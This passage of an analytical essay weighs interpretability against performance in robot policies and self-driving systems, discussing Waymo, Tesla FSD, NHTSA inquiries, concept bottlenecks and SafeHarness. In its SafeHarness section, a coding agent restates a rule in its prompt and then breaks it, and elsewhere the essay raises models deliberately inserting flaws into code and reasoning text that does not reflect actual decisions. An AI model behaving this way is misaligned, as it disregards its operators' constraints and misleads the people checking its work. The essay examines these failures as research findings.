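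On GemBench, the end-to-end policy fell further behind on long tasks, whereas pipelines should have done so if the argument about accumulating errors were right. Astra's weak results on RoboDojo's long tasks fit that argument better. As expected, retries helped, and Harness VLA succeeded more often when it could call its VLA several times. Handoffs were still a weakness, even between learned policies. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a VLA skill for picking things up succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time by itself, but chains of such skills completed only 19.5 per cent of their planned tasks' length on average. A major reason was that skills often started from scenes unlike those in their training.

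None of these studies trains the same modules both jointly and separately, so none tests whether joint training works better because it optimises the final task. GemBench comes closest, but its modular version also has a different planner, object finder and motion policy.

Test results give the least support to the argument from scale, which was that end-to-end policies would pull ahead as data and computation grew. Program-writing agents improved rapidly too, whenever their language models did. With the robot functions unchanged, ASPIRE's average on three LIBERO-PRO sets rose from 62 per cent with Opus 4.6 to between 96 and 99 per cent with newer models. Researchers have not yet measured whether agents improve faster than VLAs for the same increase in computation.

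## The same dispute in self-driving cars

Engineers have built end-to-end driving systems since at least 1989, when a small network called ALVINN steered a vehicle directly from camera and laser images. Kapse's *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) says such systems then lagged behind modular ones, largely because of limited results and interest. Several companies now run them on public roads, so the dispute over opacity involves real accidents.

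A car's instruction is usually just a route, which is simpler than what a household robot is told to do. Most of the difficulty lies in what the route leaves out, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Mistakes are also far more serious. A robot arm that misses a bowl can often try again, but a car that fails to detect a stopped lorry may kill someone, and then investigators and relatives want to know why it happened.

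The two best-known systems differ in whether they require a driver. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as driver assistance, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

### Why Tesla and Wayve chose one network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company had used modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). In 2023 Tesla announced that it was switching to end-to-end learning, the approach used by the start-up Wayve. Fortune (2025) reported that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, called the switch vindicating and recalled that Elon Musk had not believed the approach would work.

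In a post that qwagrox reproduces in the critical essay *Introduction*, Elluswamy argues that programmers can't easily write some driving trade-offs as rules, but a network can learn them from human driving. One of his examples is a large puddle, which the car can drive through or avoid by swinging briefly into the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is normally dangerous, but it is safe here because the road ahead is visibly clear.

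The puddle example is a good argument against hand-written rules but a weaker one against modules. A separate planner could also learn from human drivers if its input included the puddle, but an engineer would have to think of puddles in advance. Elluswamy also makes this point, calling the interface between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports another of his examples, whether an animal on the road intends to cross or stay put. An engineer could add a number to the interface for this, but would have to do the same for every other cue that matters.

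The essay objects that a network might learn to steer around any large, dark, shiny area, including a harmless sheet of black plastic. That would be a shortcut like those researchers found on LIBERO, but the essay reports no test of Tesla's network.

Elluswamy also appeals to Sutton's argument about scale, which is stronger for cars than for robot arms. He says Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and that software selects the most useful samples from it. That is far more than the robot data Goldberg counted, but dangerous situations make up only a small part of it.

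Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. This is plausible, since engineers don't have to rewrite rules for local signs and habits. But Waymo's more structured system was running in eleven cities by May 2026, according to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026). A fair test would compare how much new data and engineering time each system needs in the same new city.

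### What Waymo keeps readable

Waymo also trains its system end to end. Its December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes three connected networks. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers), and produces a list of objects along with learned vectors. A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane is physically clear. A world decoder uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

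Engineers decided beforehand that some of the intermediate information would describe objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these descriptions to check the car's planned paths, run simulations and help a separate model, the Critic, evaluate the driving. Engineers who know what was in a scene can also check whether the encoder found everything.

The decoder also receives the learned vectors, so these descriptions are not quite equivalent to a pipeline's log. If a car with a strict pipeline braked for no visible reason and its object list turned out to be correct, an engineer could rule out the detector. In Waymo's design, something in the vectors might still have caused the braking.

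A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and warns that purely end-to-end designs risk "black box failures". Like the checker in SEAL, the layer can reject a bad path without anyone knowing why the network proposed it. The layer also uses AI, so it needs testing too.

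In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice-president Srikanth Thirumalai goes further and says pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Neither the interview nor the August post includes test results for such a system. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing and driving data.

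### How far the designs have converged

Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not whether it has parts. By that definition, Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all have end-to-end systems. Waymo has replaced many small modules with a few large networks, while Tesla can get readable outputs from its single network. According to Merritt's summary of a talk by Elluswamy, these outputs include objects, signs, traffic lights, road boundaries and a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Engineers can also ask the model in words why it made a decision. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

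Waymo and Tesla still differ mainly in how they use the readable outputs. Waymo uses them to check paths and can stop the car from following a path that fails. Tesla's outputs help engineers debug the system but, according to Merritt, don't drive the car.

Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers, prefers separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning that engineers can train together. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Bosch's technology chief said the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. An audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were and got no clear answer. The question matters because joint training does not force a module to keep its intended role, as Glasmachers warned.

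### Reasoning text in EMMA and afterwards

Waymo has also studied a purely end-to-end design. EMMA, a research model it announced in October 2024, used Google's Gemini to turn camera images and text directly into a planned path. Waymo reported that writing out its reasoning improved EMMA's planning by 6.7 per cent. The company said the text also provided an interpretable rationale, but it listed verifying intermediate decisions among the problems still to solve. The improvement shows that the written reasoning helped EMMA plan, but it does not establish that the reasoning accurately described how EMMA chose its path.

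EMMA could also list objects and describe the road layout. Training one model on planning and these tasks together worked better than training a separate model for each, so learning to produce readable outputs did not make its planning worse.

Waymo treated EMMA as research and did not use it to drive its taxis. EMMA was slow, couldn't process long stretches of video and used neither lidar nor radar. The vision-language model in Waymo's current system has the narrower job of giving hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals, while faster networks handle immediate control. A diagram of the system in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) still includes "rationales". A written rationale may explain a change of route better than it explains a sudden swerve, because the car may have to swerve before the slower model has finished.

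Researchers need to test such text before relying on it, because Foutter and colleagues found that some driving policies adjusted their paths for hazards that their text did not reflect. Motional, another self-driving company, is working with MIT researchers to make the network itself more interpretable.

### What investigators and approval bodies ask for

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects in cars. In December 2025 it questioned Tesla about reports that FSD had run red lights, entered oncoming lanes and used turning lanes wrongly. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency requests a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Among other things, Tesla has to state:

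- whether the system was on, and any faults it had
- how it classified signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it was right
- what movement it planned, and in which lane
- what warnings the driver received, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated.

NHTSA also wants Tesla's own assessment of the causes and the "failure mechanism(s)".

A modular pipeline's log would contain much of this. If a car ran a red light, for example, the log would record how the system had classified the light and what path it had planned.

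Tesla may be able to supply the same two entries, but they would be harder to interpret. The network could output "red light" for debugging while its driving depended on something else, such as cars in the next lane starting to move. The record would then seem to show a planning error, even though the part of the network that planned the path had never used the information about the light.

Investigators can still learn a lot about an end-to-end system. In March 2026, NHTSA finished the first stage of an inquiry into nine FSD crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that the system didn't recognise that its cameras could hardly see, or didn't warn the driver until just before the crash. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD "lost track of or never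 detected" a vehicle ahead. Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults that may need different repairs, but the summary doesn't separate them. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, the year Tesla announced its change of design, so the car may have been running the older software.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked for more evidence on such crashes. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers data from the cars' crash recorders and internal networks, video with and without annotations, images of the path the system had planned, and simulated recreations of what the driver's screen showed. This evidence could establish what the system did and displayed, but it might not explain why the system planned a particular path.

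Approval bodies can rely more on testing. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 after assessing it for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. The RDW also requires monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones. Such tests can show how often a system fails in the conditions they cover, even if nobody can explain the failures.

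In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked the RDW to publish its evidence and say whether it had considered NHTSA's investigations. The RDW says it can't always release details, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a European Union meeting on approval across the bloc is now due on 15 December. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission wants safety changes first.

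### Redacted crashes

US rules require carmakers to report serious crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9 per cent of its reports, along with the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. As of October 2026, the website Electrek had linked nine fatal crashes to these reports by matching the unredacted details to local news (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*).

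In May 2026 a Model 3 ran off a street in Clute, Texas, at 104 mph, according to Tesla's report, and the driver died. Police suspected a medical emergency. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* considers whether the system contributed, the driver pressed the accelerator involuntarily, or the recorded speed was wrong. Accelerator data could probably settle much of this without analysis of a neural network. The public report doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system.

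*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in which a Model Y crossed into oncoming traffic and killed another driver. Tesla's report lists the system as "Verified Engaged", but because of the 30-second rule, that alone doesn't show that the system was steering when the car left the road.

Two other crashes are more relevant to the problem of opacity. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. An investigator would have to answer several questions to explain such a stop, and the model's opacity mainly affects the last one.

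| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Did the driver brake? | Pedal data | Withheld records |
| Had the system detected a fault? | Fault and warning logs | Withheld records |
| Did the system plan to stop? | The planned path | Withheld records |
| Why did it plan to stop? | Readable outputs, and replays with altered images | Withheld records, then an unreadable model |

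Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that in May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from its descriptions of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin. In several crashes, another vehicle had run into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. A few sentences were enough to show that the network hadn't caused those collisions. But when a robotaxi hit a metal chain at the entrance to a car park, the description didn't show whether the system had missed the chain or misjudged the distance to it.

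Redaction hides the records from the public, but NHTSA can demand them from Tesla. Even so, the agency may not have complete information. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in the company's data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency also questioned Tesla about crash reports that had arrived months late. The maker of a fully modular car could cause all the same problems.

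### Safety figures

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety figures. *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million miles driven without a human driver to the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that it avoided 47 serious crashes, which implies about three crashes where about 50 would have been expected.

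These are the company's own calculations, but the size of the difference and the matched locations make a large safety benefit likely. The calculations don't show which part of the system produces that benefit. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that a company can't assume its safety record still applies after it switches to an end-to-end design.

Tesla's public claims are weaker evidence. Its executives have called FSD ten times safer than a human driver, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators object that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader category. Suppose average cars have 10 airbag crashes and 25 towing crashes over a certain distance. An equally safe fleet would also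 have 10 airbag crashes, but comparing those 10 with the 25 towing crashes would make it look 60 per cent safer.

The senators add that Tesla compares its fairly new cars with an older national fleet and counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's rules don't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the correct rate. In its July letter, the agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

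In June 2026 the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD Supervised had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It didn't define "relevant" or compare the result with human drivers on the same roads.

Even perfect statistics for both companies would not show which architecture is safer, because the cars differ in many other ways. For example, Elluswamy has said FSD uses only cameras, without radar, lidar or high-definition maps, according to an introduction to his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

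| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | End to end | End to end |
| Readable outputs | Used to check the car's path | Used for debugging |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| High-definition maps | Yes | No |
| Human driver | None | Must supervise |
| Where it operates | Selected cities | Wherever owners use it |

Driver supervision alone makes the crash rates hard to compare. If the driver corrects an FSD mistake in time, there is no crash to count, so Tesla's rate measures the software and the driver together.

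In the crashes in poor visibility, the effects of a car's sensors can be confused with those of its architecture. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. If glare blinds the cameras, a modular pipeline that relies on them could miss a stopped car just as a single network could. With radar, either design might detect it.

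To isolate the effect of architecture, a company would have to change only the structure of the software and keep the cars, roads, sensors, maps and training data the same. It could begin in simulation by removing the structured descriptions and the validation layer separately, to see how much each contributes to safety.

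## Whether transparency has to cost performance

The comparisons between programs and end-to-end policies can't settle whether transparency reduces performance, because the two differed in their models, training data and amount of practice as well as in readability. Answering the question requires an exact definition of a trade-off and experiments that change little except readability.

Two qualities trade off if, among the best systems that engineers could build, more of one means less of the other. Let P(s) be the success rate of a system s, and T(s) its transparency, meaning how much of what determines its movements a person can read and check. With a fixed budget of data, hardware and computing time, the best performance available at transparency t or above is

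P*(t) = max P(s), over every system s that engineers could build with T(s) ≥ t.

Raising the transparency requirement t only removes systems from the choice, so the best available performance, P*, can stay level or fall but not rise. There is a trade-off wherever P* falls.

The claim that transparency has to reduce performance is about the best systems engineers could build, so it is much stronger than the claim that today's best systems are opaque. Suppose the best vision-language-action model (VLA) succeeds at some task 90 per cent of the time and the best readable system 80 per cent. The gap may exist only because more engineers have worked on VLAs, and a readable system that nobody has built yet might also reach 90 per cent. Good results for transparency are also limited in what they can prove. If adding a readable step raises a policy's success rate, the original policy was not the best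 that engineers could have built, and the same step might still lower the success rate of a better policy.

Nobody can measure P* directly, because it covers systems that don't exist yet. The available evidence comes from general arguments and from experiments on particular designs.

### Rudin's case and its limits

In her paper criticizing after-the-fact explanations, Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, where simple formulas and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks. One list predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 factors.

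Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes one that people can understand. Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model are more likely to notice mistakes in its data.

The evidence from tabular data may not apply to robots. A criminal record already summarises a person's history in terms such as "three prior offences", whereas a robot starts with pixels that mean nothing individually. Turning those pixels into meaningful quantities is much of the difficulty, and engineers usually need a neural network to do it. Re-arrest also depends on many things that no table records, so a complicated model has little extra information to use. A camera image shows much of what matters for a grasp, so a model that uses more of the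 detail can do better. The outputs differ too, since a rule list gives a yes or no, while a robot arm needs coordinated commands for several joints many times a second.

The argument about many equally good models is more promising. Imitation learning scores a network only on its movements, so some networks that fit the demonstrations might be readable. But engineers would still need a way to find one. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. TechTalks' *Deep learning doesn't need to be a black box* (2021) describes one attempt, concept whitening, in which researchers at Duke University try to make a network interpretable during training instead of explaining it afterwards.

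### Deciding only from named concepts

The cleanest test keeps the model and data fixed and adds a readable intermediate step. A written reasoning trace is one such step, but a policy can ignore what it has written. A concept bottleneck rules this out by computing the action only from named quantities:

c = f(o), a = g(c),

where o is the observation, c a list of concept values and a the action. Experts usually choose the concepts in advance, according to MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026). For a grasp, they might be the distance to the bowl's rim and whether the gripper is open. The second function never receives the image, so it can't use anything that the concepts leave out. If transparency has a cost, it should show up here.

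In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested a version of this on a real car. Their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), scores the paths the car could take using only named concepts such as "close to cyclist", and a display shows which concepts are active. The difference in driving performance was under 1 per cent.

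In one test described in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. The driver became more careful, and later analysis found that a separate safety system had braked the car. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour, and that a larger simulated study with non-experts gave similar results.

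The small performance loss is good evidence that a bottleneck can leave performance nearly intact, but it doesn't show that every bottleneck will. Tomov says the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so a stronger planner might lose more. He also warns that adding explainability naively can make a system slower and worse.

The concept names on the display also need checking. Kenny and colleagues report a precision of 0.23 for the concepts, so fewer than a quarter of those CW-Net flagged were present according to the labels. The F1 score, which also accounts for missed concepts, was 0.31 out of 1. A concept that is wrong about the scene can still correctly explain the decision, as with the phantom vehicle. But low precision could also mean that a concept's value contains information not described by its name. For example, "close to cyclist" might be 0.30 on a straight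 road and 0.34 before a bend, with no cyclist on either, and the planner could learn to slow down at 0.34. The name would then mislead anyone who read it, even though the decision depended entirely on named concepts. Also, one of the three road events that Kenny and colleagues describe involved a variant in which the concepts did not determine the driving.

### Assigning jobs to parts of a VLA

A less strict design keeps the policy's usual route from image to movement and adds parts with assigned jobs. *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to π0. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, each of which selects the vectors it draws information from. Normally, training alone determines what each head does. *GuidedVLA* adds a branch to π0's action expert and gives some of its heads one of three jobs.

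Object heads have to attend to the object the robot should grasp or the place where it should put that object. Training adds a penalty of −log m, where m is the share of their attention that falls on that region. The penalty is 1.39 when m is 25 per cent and 0.17 when it is 84 per cent. Skill heads have to produce features that let a simple classifier identify the current phase, such as picking or placing. Depth heads can use only the output of a separate network that estimates distances from the camera image. The weights connecting the new branch to the rest of π0 start at zero, so the model initially behaves as before.

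| Test | π0 | GuidedVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 68.2% | 75.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, reworded instructions only | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, eight simulated tasks | 77.4% | 90.6% |
| Real robots, familiar conditions | 55.8% | 75.8% |
| Real robots, added clutter | 44.2% | 67.5% |
| Real robots, changed lighting | 57.5% | 79.2% |

Each real-robot figure covers 120 attempts at six tasks on two robots. Of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, the guided policy did slightly worse only on reworded instructions, which makes sense because none of the added jobs concerns language.

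The improvement may have come from the extra information the guided policy learned from, rather than from readability. Other AI models marked the objects and labelled the phases, people checked the results, and the depth network was pretrained. A control experiment partly separates these effects. When Jia and colleagues trained all the heads on all the jobs, the policy did worse than when the jobs were divided among them, and the features for different jobs became mixed. Dividing the jobs therefore seems to have improved performance as well as making the parts easier to identify.

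GuidedVLA is still only partly transparent. The original branch and the remaining heads have no assigned function, so the arm could go to the plate while the object heads attend to the bowl. In one test, replacing the depth features with noise lowered success from about 75 to about 15 per cent, so the policy does depend on at least one of the new parts. But an attention map shows a region of the image, not a position in metres, so it couldn't reveal the 4 cm error in the earlier bowl example.

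### Joint training with a physical interface

Engineers can also keep a pipeline's interface and train the modules on either side of it together. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, did this with a small race car. (Their system has no connection to the failure monitor MIND.) A neural network estimates the car's position and heading from a laser scan and its previous estimate. A fixed formula then computes the steering angle:

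δ = k_h e_head + arctan(k_e e_cross / v),

where e_head is the error in heading, e_cross the distance from the planned path, v the speed, and k_h and k_e are adjustable weights. With their settings of 1.3 and 1.8, a car that is 20 cm off the path, 0.1 radians off in heading and moving at 2 metres a second steers by about 0.31 radians, or 18 degrees. Anyone with a calculator can check this.

Jahncke and Betz first trained the network to estimate the true position. They then switched to training it on the car's tracking error, passing the error signal back through the steering formula. In simulation, this reduced the average distance from the path by 10 to 77 per cent, depending on the track. On one real track, the distance fell from about 20 to 10 cm. In the one scenario where they also trained the formula's two weights, training the network and weights together reduced the distance from 25.8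 to 20.0 cm. Training only the network reduced it to 23.3 cm, and training only the weights reduced it to 22.7 cm.

This experiment trains the same modules separately and together, which the comparisons of robot arms did not do. It supports the argument for joint training, but it also shows that engineers can get that benefit and keep the interface.

The interface did become less reliable, though. In five of the six scenarios, the second stage of training didn't penalise wrong positions, so the network could output a false position whenever that made the formula steer better. Glasmachers had warned of this problem. Jahncke and Betz therefore also run an unaltered copy of the network, so an engineer can see both the best estimate of where the car is and the position the steering formula used.

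The car drove alone, following a precomputed path on a track it had trained on. Position, heading and speed describe that task almost completely. Jahncke and Betz also didn't compare their system with a single network trained to map laser scans to steering angles, so an opaque design might have done even better.

### Explicit constraints and readable code

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest leads for a partly readable system. The team tested robots on SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to LIBERO tasks, either beside the target or in the robot's way. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre.

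| System | Completed the task | Left the obstacle undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Coding agent without the harness | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% |

SafeHarness and the plain coding agent both use GPT-6 Astra. In SafeHarness, a vision model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the language model proposes a route as a series of points. A separate program rejects any route that would bring the gripper or the object it is holding within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the language model then has to plan again. If the obstacle is right beside the target, another rule makes the gripper approach from the side with the most room.

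Without the harness, writing code was not enough to keep the coding agent from touching the obstacle. Its prompt already included a rule against this, and the agent often repeated the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. With stored skills, the share of episodes in which Astra both completed the task and left the obstacle alone fell from 30.9 to 18.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent had acquired those skills in scenes without obstacles and reused them, much as π0.5 reuses familiar movements. Adding only the route check raised the share of undisturbed obstacles from 34.4 to 80.0 per cent.

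Explicit constraints also help an opaque policy. AEGIS is a layer of conventional control software that changes π0.5's commands when they would bring the arm too close to the obstacle. It raised the share of undisturbed obstacles by more than 50 percentage points. But it can't choose a different route, and on the long tasks, where the arm has to get past the obstacle twice, it lowered π0.5's success rate from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

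The constraint can therefore work with an unreadable policy, as long as the obstacle's position is readable. π0.5's low score also doesn't show what an end-to-end policy could achieve, because π0.5 was never trained to avoid obstacles. More training data might not be enough, however. Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark on which ten times as many collision-free demonstrations lowered the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

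In driving, *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar check with a choice between planners. A rule-based planner and a learned one propose paths, and a separate program checks the proposals and selects one at each step. In tests, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, while the combination caused 16. On a benchmark of unusual traffic situations, the combination scored 22.8 per cent higher than the better of the two planners. An engineer can trace why the program chose the learned planner's path, though not why the learned planner proposed it, a limit that Waymo's validation layer shares.

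### Readable programs by unreadable authors

Program-writing agents produce readable programs, but the language model that writes them has far more weights than a VLA and is no easier to understand. A sceptic could say that these agents only move the opacity somewhere else. Even so, being able to read the program serves a different purpose from understanding the model that wrote it.

An engineer can diagnose a failure by examining the program the language model wrote. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that closes its gripper on empty air beside the handle of a moka pot. The program's grasp routine aims at the centre of the pot's outline, so the engineer changes it to aim at the handle and runs the program again from many starting positions. The engineer doesn't need to know why the language model chose the centre, just as they wouldn't need to know why a human programmer had made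 the same mistake. A comment in the code might give a reason, but it could be as misleading as a VLA's reasoning trace, and it has no effect on what the robot does.

Who wrote a program matters when people have to trust code that nobody has tested or read. The program may contain a branch for dropped objects that never ran during testing. A model that writes thousands of programs may also repeat the same subtle mistake in all of them, or insert a flaw deliberately. People could find such problems, but only by reading all the code carefully, and other models can't yet be relied on to do the checking for them. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 vision-language models judged whether a robot had succeeded with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing.

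If a readable program calls a neural detector or a VLA, that part stays as opaque as a neural module in a pipeline.

Some agents write no program and choose every movement themselves. Each episode leaves a list of tool calls, such as "move the gripper to this position" and "close the gripper". Li and colleagues don't count this list as a program, because each call is a single decision that the robot carries out immediately. The list contains no rule for handling the bowl in a different place, so if an engineer moves the bowl and replays the list, the arm goes to the old position. AMP1 falls in between, since it writes short pieces of code but decides what to write next while the robot is working.

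| | Program written beforehand | Agent that chooses each movement | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a failure | The code and the result of each call | Requested positions and results | Images and motor commands |
| What decides the next movement | The code | The language model | The policy network |
| What an engineer can change | A line of code | The prompt, the tools or their limits | The training data or the surrounding software |

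A list of calls is still useful for diagnosis. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes an agent that specified each arm position directly. After an apple fell out of reach, the agent kept requesting positions under the table and behind the robot's base. The coordinates show that the agent needs limits on where it can send the arm, but not why it kept trying. There is no line of code to correct, so engineers have to add the limits to the tools.

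The agent also moved roughly, even though its commands were readable. It lost its grip 811 times, in 333 of 510 episodes, and sometimes turned the wrist through a large angle almost instantly. There were no wrist turns that large when π0.5 controlled the arm for part of the task.

### Where a trade-off remains

Transparency is most likely to reduce performance when a task depends on something nobody can describe in named quantities. Suppose a robot is pushing a plug into a socket and the plug catches on the edge. A force sensor may deliver a thousand readings a second, and an engineer can print each one in newtons. But the robot has to recognise which pattern of readings calls for a slight tilt and which for a harder push, and even an expert may be unable to describe the difference. A network trained on enough examples could learn the pattern, whereas a bottleneck that passed on only "the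 plug is stuck" would discard it.

In the FORCA experiment, programs that often failed to open a drawer succeeded every time once they had force data. They had failed only because they lacked that measurement, although the failures looked like a drawback of using readable code. Failures with cloth or liquids might also be fixed once someone finds the right quantities, or they might depend on quantities that nobody can name.

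Transparency can also slow the robot down if it has to wait for a language model to write each step or for a person to approve it.

Named quantities also take work, because someone has to choose them and label the training data. With a fixed budget, those hours can't go into recording more demonstrations. Jia and colleagues' software reduced the time needed to label 50 episodes from 43.5 minutes by hand to about 4 minutes. But their method works only for factors that people have defined in advance, and they say automatic labelling is difficult for continuous tasks, which don't divide neatly into phases.

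Transparency can reduce performance under a strict standard even when it doesn't under a looser one. MIND-Stack's joint training reduced the tracking error while the interface still carried a position in metres. If engineers also required that position to be accurate, they would have to limit the second stage of training and might lose part of that improvement. Running a second network avoids this but uses more computing power.

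Any remaining trade-off need not affect the whole task. SafeHarness plans and checks the route in readable steps, and calls an opaque VLA only once the gripper is within 3 cm of the target. If the robot knocks over a bottle on the way, an engineer can inspect the boxes, the route and the check. If the grasp fails, the engineer knows the error probably occurred in the last 3 cm, but has to find the cause by experiment.
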